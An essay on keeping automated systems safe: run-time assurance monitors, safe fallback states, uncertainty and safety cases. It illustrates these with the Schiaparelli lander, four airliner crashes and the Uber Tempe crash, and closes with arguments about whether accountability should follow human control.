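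1. Read the system's current state and the primary controller's next command.
2. Predict the state that the command would lead to.
3. Check whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, carry out the command. If not, carry out the backup's command instead.

In symbols, let x be the current state, p the primary command, b the backup command and F(x, p) the predicted next state. If S is the set of states from which the backup can avoid failure indefinitely, the rule is:

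command = p if F(x, p) is in S, otherwise b

Suppose a car is 60 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second. The primary controller commands the car to hold that speed. The backup controller can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in 56.25 metres. The safeguard checks the primary controller's command every tenth of a second, during which the car covers 3 metres. At the first check, holding speed would leave 57 metres, which is enough to stop, so the safeguard allows the command. At the next check, holding speed would leave only 54 metres, so the backup controller brakes immediately and the car stops 75 centimetres from the wall.

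If the car starts in a safe state, it stays in one, because in each cycle it either moves to a state that the monitor has checked or follows a backup that can keep it safe. This holds whatever commands the primary controller gives, so engineers can prove the system safe without understanding the neural network. They need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch, and they can replace the network later without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues add that run-time assurance is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

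The proof depends on the model used for the predictions. If that model is based on a dry road when it is raining, the monitor switches to the backup too late to stop the car.

Engineers must also work out which states belong to S. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switching logic can only be as good as their description of S. A simple shape that fits inside S takes little computation to check but leaves out many safe states, so the backup takes over when it does not need to. Simulating the backup's path during operation can cover more of S, but long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

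If a backup hands control back to the primary controller as soon as the danger passes, the primary controller may cause the same danger again, and control may switch back and forth between them. Some designs therefore keep the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a person assessing the fault. Safeguards can also conflict. One might make an aircraft climb to avoid the ground, taking it into airspace that another is supposed to keep it out of.

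### Retreating to a safe state

When a system cannot continue, its backup controller must bring it to a stable state without human help. For road vehicles, engineers call this state a minimal risk condition, and it is usually a stop. For other machines, Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a spacecraft in a safe orbit and an aeroplane circling at a safe height, though the aeroplane can circle only while its fuel lasts.

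A stop can be dangerous because of what is around the vehicle. Suppose the delivery van loses a sensor and stops in its lane just after a bend, where drivers behind first see it from 90 metres away. At 30 metres per second, even an attentive driver could not stop in time. The van has reached its own safe state but put the drivers behind it in a region beyond human control. A stop in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be worse.

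The van would do better to continue slowly to a lay-by, but then it has to steer and watch the traffic with whatever equipment still works. A safe stop therefore requires enough spare sensors, brakes and computing power for one last manoeuvre after a failure. Designers also have to decide in advance when stopping at once is less risky.

### The Schiaparelli landing

Schiaparelli, a European lander sent to test how to land on Mars, crashed on 19 October 2016, 125 seconds after its parachute opened. Its radio signal took at least three minutes to reach Earth, so engineers could not have learned of the problem before the crash. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the findings of the European Space Agency's inquiry, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired.

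| Seconds after the parachute fired | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 | The lander swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure |
| 40 | It drops its heat shield as planned |
| 56 | It switches on its radar, which works correctly |
| 83 | The software starts to use the radar readings for landing |
| 86 | It releases the parachute |
| 88 | It fires the thrusters |
| 91 | It turns the thrusters off, 3.7 km above the ground |
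| 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 540 km/h |

A sensor is saturated when a movement exceeds what it can measure. Schiaparelli's sensor raised a warning flag, and while the flag lasted, the software assumed that the lander was rotating steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth under the parachute. The software added up this false rotation, which produced an error of about 165 degrees, and so it treated the lander as nearly upside down.

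The engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, that would produce an error of about 2 degrees, whereas an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second to build up. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

The radar then measured the distance to the ground along the direction in which it pointed. To convert this distance r into a height h, the software used the lander's estimated angle from the vertical, θ:

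h = r cos θ

The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software would have converted a true distance of 5 kilometres into a height of minus 4.8 kilometres. The software detected that the radar and the rotation sensor disagreed, but after five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a faulty estimate of the lander's angle, so the software kept the wrong angle. The negative height met the conditions for releasing the parachute and then for turning off the thrusters.

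The Schiaparelli lander could not avoid the region beyond human control, because it had to slow down somehow, and it could not stop and wait in mid-air. Having full authority to act did not help, because it used that authority to drop its parachute. The designers could still have narrowed its inputs, for example by having it ignore the rotation sensor while the parachute opened, which the inquiry suggested considering for the next mission.

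Run-time assurance would have caught the error only if the monitor had checked whether its data were plausible. A monitor that relied on the same false height would have approved every command. The inquiry recommended simple checks, such as confirming that the height was not negative and had not fallen from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. The lander's radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which was evidence that it was not upside down.

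The lander's software did detect a disagreement, but its designers had given it no useful way to respond. To survive, the lander also needed a backup mode. The inquiry thought such a mode could have worked out the lander's tilt from the radar and perhaps landed it safely even after the first error.

### Random variation, missing knowledge and incomplete models

The parachute's violent motion surprised the engineers, although they had simulated the descent many times with randomly varied conditions. Their model left out the way a parachute's open area pulses at supersonic speed, so no number of runs could have revealed that effect. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, the sensor saturated in many of the simulated landings.

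*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) classifies what engineers do not know into three types. Aleatory uncertainty is random variation within a model. Epistemic uncertainty is knowledge that engineers know they lack, such as the exact value of a quantity in the model. Ontological uncertainty means that the model leaves out something relevant and the engineers do not realise it.

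Their example is a car's camera that can recognise only cars and pedestrians, on a road where 60 per cent of objects are cars, 30 per cent are pedestrians and 10 per cent are something else. Which object comes next is random. How often the camera confuses a car with a pedestrian is unknown, but more testing will show it. The camera's model does not include the remaining objects, such as a kangaroo or a fallen mattress.

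In this illustrative example, the camera misses 4.5 per cent of cars and pedestrians, which is about 4 per cent of all objects. It also misses 70 per cent of unfamiliar objects, which is 7 per cent of all objects. Most of the objects it misses are therefore from the smallest group, and more pictures of cars would not help.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives an example of missing knowledge. Just after a car starts, its software has only a rough value for the wheel diameter, which makes its speed reading uncertain, but measurements on the road soon improve it. According to the paper, separating this kind of uncertainty from random variation is not crucial, because engineers can express both as probabilities and include them in a risk estimate, which they cannot do for something they have not thought of.

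Gansch and Adee describe four ways to deal with uncertainty. Prevention avoids it through simpler designs or narrower operating conditions. Removal reduces it by analysing the system before release and observing it in use. Tolerance keeps the system safe despite it, for example with different kinds of sensor that are unlikely to fail in the same way. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, which helps a firm decide whether to release the system. They recommend starting with prevention, but they do not expect prevention and removal to be enough on open roads.

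They also argue that tolerance can hardly cope with gaps in the model, because designers can build in only what they know, and that it is better to find such gaps by observing the system in use. That approach suits a fleet of cars, though people may be hurt while the firm learns, but not a lander with a single attempt. Their view of tolerance also seems too pessimistic in light of Schiaparelli. A check for negative height would have caught the error even if the designers knew nothing about pulsing parachutes, because it tests for an impossible result, whatever the cause.

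### Safety cases and design records

Civil aviation regulators require the most serious failures to occur less than about once every billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that long, so testing alone cannot show that a new design meets the target. Engineers in many industries instead write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment.

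The main claim in a safety case for the delivery van might be that the van can drive itself safely on dry motorways at up to 108 kilometres an hour. That claim would rest on narrower claims that the van detects rain, can brake within the distance its sensors cover, and can reach a lay-by after a fault. Each needs evidence, such as a calculation or a track test. This structure lets a reviewer pick any claim and ask what supports it.

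Burton and McDermid list several reasons to doubt such an argument. The evidence may be weak, the reasoning may have gaps, or the main claim may set the wrong standard for safety. A sound argument can also become unsound when the system, the roads or the public's expectations change. They criticise ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for systems that work as specified but still cause danger, for giving no guidance on how to set a numerical limit for the remaining unknown hazards. A firm that follows the standard must therefore still decide for itself how much unknown risk is acceptable.

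Records of design choices let reviewers check the assumptions behind the argument. Schiaparelli's design assumed that the sensor's flag would last 15 milliseconds, and a reviewer who asked for evidence would have found none. Nobody had measured or recorded the flag's real duration when the sensor arrived from its supplier, or tested how the sensor behaved when saturated.

The inquiry also traced the weak fault detection to budget and schedule pressures. Money was short throughout the project, so the team gave up duplicate electronics, and pressure to meet the launch date then encouraged shortcuts in planning for faults. Asatiani and colleagues warn that if organisations do not document the decisions behind an AI system, the reasons remain only in the code or in the memories of employees, who take that knowledge with them when they leave. If a court or regulator later asks the designer to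 justify an undocumented decision, there may be nobody who can explain it.

### Whether to automate part of a task

Schiaparelli had to land itself, but a car designer can choose how much to leave to the driver. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) argue for a "cliff-edge" principle, under which a task belongs either to the human or to the machine. Designers would hold automation back until it can take over the whole task, then automate fully in one step, skipping the stages in which the machine does most of the work and a person stands by. The principle follows from Bainbridge's observation that people who rarely need to act are badly prepared when they do.

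Young and Stanton make an exception for parts of a task that need little conscious thought or a response faster than any human's, such as stability control in a car. For the rest, they would use the same technology to inform the driver. The sensors that let a car keep its distance automatically could instead warn the driver when she gets too close, and she would stay practised and alert because she would still be driving.

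One objection is that more people will die if we wait. Young and Stanton cite models in which automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that such figures may leave out the accidents that partial automation causes, and that better information for drivers would provide some of the benefit sooner. This reply is reasonable for cars that still need a driver on standby, but weaker for cars that don't. Young and Stanton ask for "perfect reliability" before the machine takes over, but a car that needs no human backup may still crash sometimes. If it crashes less often than people do, holding it back until it is perfect would lead to more deaths.

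They expected full automation of driving to take several decades, but driverless taxis already carry passengers in parts of some cities. These taxis combine the cliff-edge principle with an operating envelope, since the machine does all the driving but only in places its designers have approved.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, defend designs that keep people in control of safety-critical operations throughout. They would analyse each critical task early in the design, match the workload to what people can manage, and provide displays that operators can understand at a glance. They base this on published research, accident investigations and discussions with experts, and take aviation as their main model. But they observe that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to notice what is happening, understand it and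 act correctly. An operator at an industrial plant may sometimes have that long, but the student in the F-16 lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

Both sides want people to be actively involved in a task while they are responsible for it, so they disagree less than they seem to. It matters more whether the person can check the machine's work before it causes harm. The Danish case workers can, so it is reasonable for them to share the task with a machine. A driver watching a nearly perfect car often cannot check what it does in time to prevent harm.

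The F-16 offers another way to divide the work. The pilot flies, which keeps him in practice, and the machine takes over only for the few seconds when he cannot save himself. In a partly automated car, the human has to take over when the machine fails, often when she is least able to.

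## What happened when designs relied on control that operators lacked?

Many designs rely on the operator to step in when automation fails. This did not work in five crashes between 2009 and 2019, which killed 584 people. A Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam, an Airbus A330 in the Atlantic, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in Indonesia and Ethiopia. In Arizona, an Uber test car hit a pedestrian.

Investigators reconstructed these crashes in detail, often to the second, so we can examine how much control the operators had. They write their reports to identify causes and generally leave blame to prosecutors and courts.

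### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport stalled, meaning its wings stopped producing enough lift to keep it flying. It fell into a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the crash to a faulty radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. The aircraft had two, and the autothrottle, which sets engine power, used the left one unless that system detected its own failure. On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of minus 8 feet and signalled no fault. The autothrottle cuts the engines to idle for touchdown when the height reading is under 27 feet and the aircraft is set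 up for landing, so it cut them while the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet.

The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. As the speed fell, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the aircraft on the path to the runway.

| Seconds from the stall warning | Event |
|---|---|
| About 90 before | The autothrottle cuts power, and the pilots' displays show the word "RETARD" |
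| 71 before | A pilot mentions the altimeter fault, and the captain confirms it |
| 43 before | The aircraft passes 1,000 feet |
| 24 before | The speed falls below the 144 knots the crew selected |
| 9 before | The box around the speed reading turns amber and flashes |
| 0 | The control columns shake to warn of a stall, at 460 feet |
| 1 after | The first officer pushes the thrust levers forward |
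| 2 to 3 after | The captain takes over, and the autothrottle pulls the levers back to idle |
| 9 after | The levers reach full power |
| About 15 after | The aircraft hits the ground |

For most of this time, nothing looked wrong. Air traffic control had directed the aircraft onto its approach from above the usual path, so the crew wanted it to slow down and descend, and they expected the engines to idle. The clearest early sign of a problem was the word "RETARD". The Board cites research from the 1990s showing that pilots do not actively look at such messages.

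The crew knew that the left altimeter was faulty but had good reason to think it didn't matter, because the right autopilot was flying and Boeing's documentation implied that the right altimeter was therefore in use. No manual or training course explained that the autothrottle still depended on the left one. The Board concluded that the crew could not have been expected to work out what the fault meant.

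Boeing knew about the problem by 2004, when its safety reviewers discussed two flights on which the same fault had cut the power, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. They decided it was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. That year Boeing also updated a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, telling them not to use the autothrottle for landing if its altimeter was already out of order. But it gave pilots no procedure for an altimeter that failed in flight.

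From 2006, some new 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and did not cut the power if their readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including this one, had a different make of autothrottle that could not run the software.

Boeing also based its risk estimate on poor data. The accident aircraft had recorded false heights 148 times in 1,143 flights, but pilots reported only a few of these errors. Turkish Airlines' safety department received 550 reports from flight crews in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters.

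There is also a strong case against the crew. Turkish Airlines required pilots to abandon a landing in poor visibility if the aircraft was not fully prepared by 1,000 feet. The crew continued even though the aircraft was too fast, its engines were idling and they had not finished the landing checklist. For the last 24 seconds before the stall warning, the displays in front of them showed their speed falling while they worked through that checklist. Simulator tests showed that applying full power immediately after the warning would have saved the aircraft. Other crews had coped with the fault on this aircraft on each of the two previous days. Albright (2016), himself a pilot, complains that the Dutch investigators wrote about the crew as if they were bystanders.

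The crew's recovery was slow partly because of gaps in training and procedure. The captain had last trained for a stall warning about 13 years earlier, and the rules did not require him to practise again. The first officer reacted within a second, but the autothrottle undid his correction, and Boeing's recovery procedure did not include switching it off first. Once the aircraft had stalled, it needed 500 to 800 feet to recover and had at most 450, so no pilot could have saved it.

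The division of blame between the pilots and Boeing was disputed. In a 2020 investigation for *The New York Times*, republished by the NZ Herald, Chris Hamby compared drafts and documents and found that American officials and Boeing had jointly objected to the draft report. The Board then deleted a remark that it was "remarkable" that some airlines had no access to the software fix, and added criticism of the pilots. It had also commissioned a study from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009) acknowledged the pilots' serious errors but also held Boeing responsible. The Board published the study only after Hamby's article appeared, as the newspaper reported in *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. Boeing told Hamby that manufacturers normally work with investigators.

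Dutch prosecutors brought no charges. According to Fox News, they said the pilots knew about the altimeter problem and should have been able to compensate for it. But the pilots knew only that a height reading was wrong. To compensate, they also needed to know that the reading controlled their engines.

### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigators, ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed readings became wrong, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m. The captain had left the cockpit eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to take over. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and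 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

Without reliable speed readings, the A330's computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks the aircraft's normal protection against stalling. The design therefore gave the copilots manual control just as it removed their main safeguard, at night and at high altitude, where an aircraft has less margin for error.

The design assumed that the pilots would recognise the loss of airspeed readings and apply a procedure for setting the nose angle and engine power without them. They never connected the lost readings with that procedure. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. When the captain returned to the cockpit, a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was already falling.

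AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and that neither pilot mentioned it. The warning later became misleading because the software ignored the stall sensors whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. It stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speed rose, and stopped again when he raised the nose.

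The engines and flight controls worked throughout, and the speed readings recovered within about a minute. For a time, a pilot who recognised the stall could have ended it by lowering the nose. Crews on earlier Airbus flights had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control. The BEA listed the pilots' inappropriate control inputs and their failure to identify the stall among the causes. But the design relied on the copilots being able to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings, which the airline had not trained either of them to do.

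The companies also knew that the probes could ice up. AVweb reports that modifications to the aircraft, including new probes, began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had analysed earlier cases of icing and decided not to require new probes.

French courts disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial. In 2023 a court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It found that they had been negligent, but it was not certain that their negligence had caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted them, calling them "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026).

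The court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe", according to the magazine Airways, because the companies could have dealt sooner with the icing and with inadequate pilot training. It fined each company 225,000 euros, the maximum according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law, in *AF447 Flight* (2026). Air France said it would appeal too, according to Štandard's *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash* (2026), so the conviction is not yet final.

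The words "solely and entirely" and the BEA's list of pilot errors can both be right, because the BEA investigated the cause of the crash while the court ruled on who was at fault. The pilots' actions caused the stall, but the pilots may not deserve blame if their employer had not prepared them and the manufacturer knew that the probes could fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new 737 MAX models with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the tailplane when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air becomes too steep.

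The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Lion Air flight, a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, according to Gates, Miletich and colleagues at *The Seattle Times*. They also found that the original safety analysis understated how far MCAS could move the tailplane and did not account for MCAS restarting each time the pilot corrected it.

Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and counter a false activation of MCAS. In September 2020 the US House transport committee reported that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". MCAS moved the tailplane at about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a pilot would have had about 1.1 degrees of movement to correct after four seconds and the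 full 2.5 after ten.

Boeing's other simulator tests were also easier than the real emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined them in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), and an NTSB official quoted by Air101 (2019) said that they left out alerts that the same sensor failure would set off. The Ethiopian pilots faced alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions*, 2019). Boeing had effectively measured how fast pilots respond to one clear symptom, but the crews first had to work out which of several symptoms mattered.

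According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report of April 2019, a stall warning began just after take-off. About 76 seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The pilots partly corrected this with switches on the control column, but MCAS pushed again five seconds after they released the switches. Thirty-five seconds after the first push, the first officer called for them to cut power to the tailplane's motor, as Boeing's checklist required.

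This stopped MCAS, but the pilots then had to move the tailplane with a hand wheel, and they could not. The engines were still near take-off power, so the aircraft was flying very fast, and the force of the air had probably made the wheel too hard to turn. More than two and a half minutes after the first officer's call, the pilots' electric switches were working again, so one of the pilots had evidently restored power to the motor. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

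The Ethiopian Airlines crew had been given more information than the Lion Air crew. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS. After it, Boeing told airlines about false activations and pointed pilots to an existing checklist for a tailplane that moves by itself. But Boeing still withheld critical safety information from Ethiopian Airlines' pilots despite the airline's repeated requests, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report*.

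Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* Boeing's position that the pilots should have quickly diagnosed the problem and followed the checklist. Some evidence supports this. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta. They did not note in the aircraft's log that they had cut the power, so the next crew lacked a useful clue. In its later comments on the Ethiopian investigation, the NTSB wrote that the pilots could have recovered if they had managed the trim and engine power properly.

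But a design that depends on pilots quickly handling a fault they may never have heard of needs better evidence than Boeing had. The NTSB's chairman said, in a statement quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, that neither crew had responded as expected by Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the aircraft.

The criminal case against Boeing concerned what it had told the FAA, and no American criminal court ruled on whether the design was negligent. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government, because two of its technical pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. Boeing agreed to pay about 2.5 billion dollars, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors suspended the case. In 2024 they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In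 2025 the two sides reached a new agreement worth about 1.1 billion dollars that required no guilty plea, and the judge dismissed the case that November. The only individual charged was Boeing's former chief technical pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's technical findings, in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, give this timeline:

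| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent but holds back its response for a second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car starts to slow down |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

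The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB report quoted by Fortune (2019).

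Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. They had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever their own system was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene in an emergency, although the system was not designed to alert her to one.

If she depended on the software, she had too little time to stop the car. It was travelling at about 19 metres per second, so by the braking formula it needed about 23 metres to stop at a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. It was about that far away 1.2 seconds before impact. Only full braking at that instant might have stopped it in time, and no human could have reacted so fast. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver waiting for it to do anything.

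She could have acted before the alarm, though. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react needed about 51 metres to stop, so she could have stopped if she had recognised the danger 2.7 seconds before impact. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to the NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. She first told investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's display and had not used her phones until she called for help. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), rejected that account and gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road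 because her phone distracted her.

The report also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against the complacency that comes with monitoring automation. Months earlier, the company had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. It seldom checked the in-car videos to see whether drivers were watching the road. But she had been driving for only about 19 minutes, so the usual decline in attention over a long watch does not fully explain why she looked away for so long.

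An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Could the operators have prevented the crashes?

In each of these crashes, there was a period after the automation failed when someone could still have prevented the harm, though the operators' chances of doing so differed greatly.

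The Tempe crash was the easiest to prevent. The safety driver needed to watch the road and brake, which was the main thing Uber employed her to do. She didn't need to understand the software or learn any unusual procedure.

The Lion Air pilots had the weakest control. They could move the tailplane, but nobody had told them about MCAS, so they did not know why it kept moving and could not predict when it would move again. The previous evening's crew showed that recovery was physically possible, but one success by three pilots is poor evidence that most crews of two would manage it. The Ethiopian pilots knew more and chose the right switches, but by then they were flying so fast that the next step was very difficult.

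The Amsterdam and Atlantic crashes fall in between. Other crews had coped with the same kinds of fault. The Dutch Safety Board lists 12 reports to Boeing, from 1999 to July 2009, of false altitudes that made the autothrottle cut power. Only the Amsterdam flight crashed. That suggests about 92 per cent of crews coped, and the real share was probably higher because crews who recovered often filed no report. On the car industry's scale, such a fault would count as "normally controllable".

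This record counts against both the pilots of flight 1951, since most of their colleagues did better, and Boeing's decision to leave the fault to pilots. A manufacturer whose aircraft fly millions of hours a year can expect that a crew will eventually be distracted, badly trained or facing several problems at once, even if it can't predict which crew.

Hindsight makes the operators' mistakes look more obvious than they were. The Dutch Safety Board warns that once people know a flight ended badly, they look for bad decisions to explain it. The same caution applies to designers, since Boeing receives about 400,000 technical reports a year and very few concerned altimeters that affected the autothrottle. But by 2004 Boeing had identified the failure that later caused the crash.

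Designers and operating organisations also had more time to act than operators did, and in each case a remedy existed or soon followed. Boeing had software to compare altimeters three years before the Amsterdam crash and developed a version for the older aircraft after it. New probes were on their way to Air France's A330s. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

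The penalties did not match this division of control. The pilots in all four airliners died, so no court could try them. The Uber safety driver survived, and she is the only person convicted over any of the five crashes. She was seriously at fault, but Uber faced no criminal charge even though it had switched off the emergency braking, removed the second employee and given her no useful warning.

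## Should accountability follow control?

If a driver could not have stopped the van in time, it seems unfair to punish her for the crash and fairer to turn to the people who put her in that position. Grote's proposal to move accountability to designers and operating organisations relies on this intuition. It can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person to account only for what she could understand and affect.
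2. In a region beyond human control, the operator could not both understand and affect what happened.
3. Designers and operating organisations chose to build and use the system, knowing that it would enter such regions.
4. Therefore designers and operating organisations should answer for harm there, and the operator should not.

The operator's lack of control can excuse her, but it does not by itself show that anyone else should be held accountable. Holding designers and organisations accountable also requires showing that they had the understanding and influence she lacked.

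### Blame, explanation and luck

Philosophers call the first premise the control condition. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) says it requires that the person knew the relevant facts, could freely decide to act and had suitable alternatives. He thinks people already apply this condition to machines. An operator learns from the manual how a device will behave, which gives her control over it. If she burns her house down with a candle that worked normally, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because people don't expect candles to explode.

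Matthias also describes a technician who steers a Mars rover from Earth. The rover falls into a hole because of the signal delay and a sandstorm. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

An example from the philosopher Bernard Williams challenges the control condition. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Few people would blame him, but most would be appalled if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Philosophers call these cases of moral luck, because what we think a person owes seems to depend on events he did not control.

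Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the lorry driver is morally answerable for the death. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did everything the duty required. The driver owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. He may only need to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

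To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a parent has good reason to take her children to the beach today but cannot, the reason remains, and she should do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Similarly, the driver's duty to avoid hitting people still requires something of him after he has hit someone. Kiener does not consider this argument conclusive. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement.

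One could also say that the driver should speak to the parents out of decency, without being responsible for anything. This dispute hardly matters for accountability in Bovens's sense. An inquiry has to question the operator before it can know whether she had control, so control cannot be a condition for having to explain oneself. Control is a much more plausible condition for blame and punishment. So the delivery driver should still have to explain what she saw and did, even if the explanation clears her.

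Some critics reject the control condition. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) describes two of their arguments. Santoro and colleagues point out that societies often hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control, and Johnson gives the example of strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that answering for a dangerous product is part of an engineer's profession. Strict liability shows that a society can make someone pay damages without blaming them, so it doesn't refute the claim that blame requires control. Engineers do have more to answer for, but largely because they control how carefully they design and test a product before anyone uses it.

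### Accepting the job and earlier choices

Agreeing to a duty does not make it possible to perform, though an operator may have agreed to answer for whatever happens. Uber's safety driver chose a job that paid her to watch the road and step in, but her consent does not show that the job was achievable. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, propose that a role's duties should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the person's other duties. They give instantaneous takeover of an autonomous vehicle as an example of an unrealistic demand.

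If the delivery driver's contract required her to "intervene whenever necessary", it would cover crashes that no driver could prevent, such as the one with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. Agreeing to that term would not enable her to stop in time. But she can agree to watch the road, and it is fair to hold her accountable if she doesn't.

She may also have lost control through her own earlier choices. A drunk driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a pedestrian lacks control at that moment, but he had control when he decided to drink and then drive. Following responsibility back to an earlier choice is called tracing. Tracing explains why the Tempe driver is not excused by her lack of time just before the impact, which was partly the result of looking away from the road.

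Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen, when making the earlier choice, roughly what it might lead to. Anyone who drinks before driving can foresee a crash. The copilots of Air France 447 had also made earlier choices, such as joining the airline and taking its courses. But the airline decided what to train them for, and those choices gave them no reason to expect that they would one day have to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable speed readings.

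The same crash can result from different people's choices, depending on who set the speed. Where bends hide obstacles until they are 60 metres away, an attentive driver can stop in time from 15 metres per second but not from 30. If the driver knew this and raised the van's speed setting anyway, she gave up her own control, but if the company fixed the speed at 30 metres per second or set a timetable that required it, the company took that control from her.

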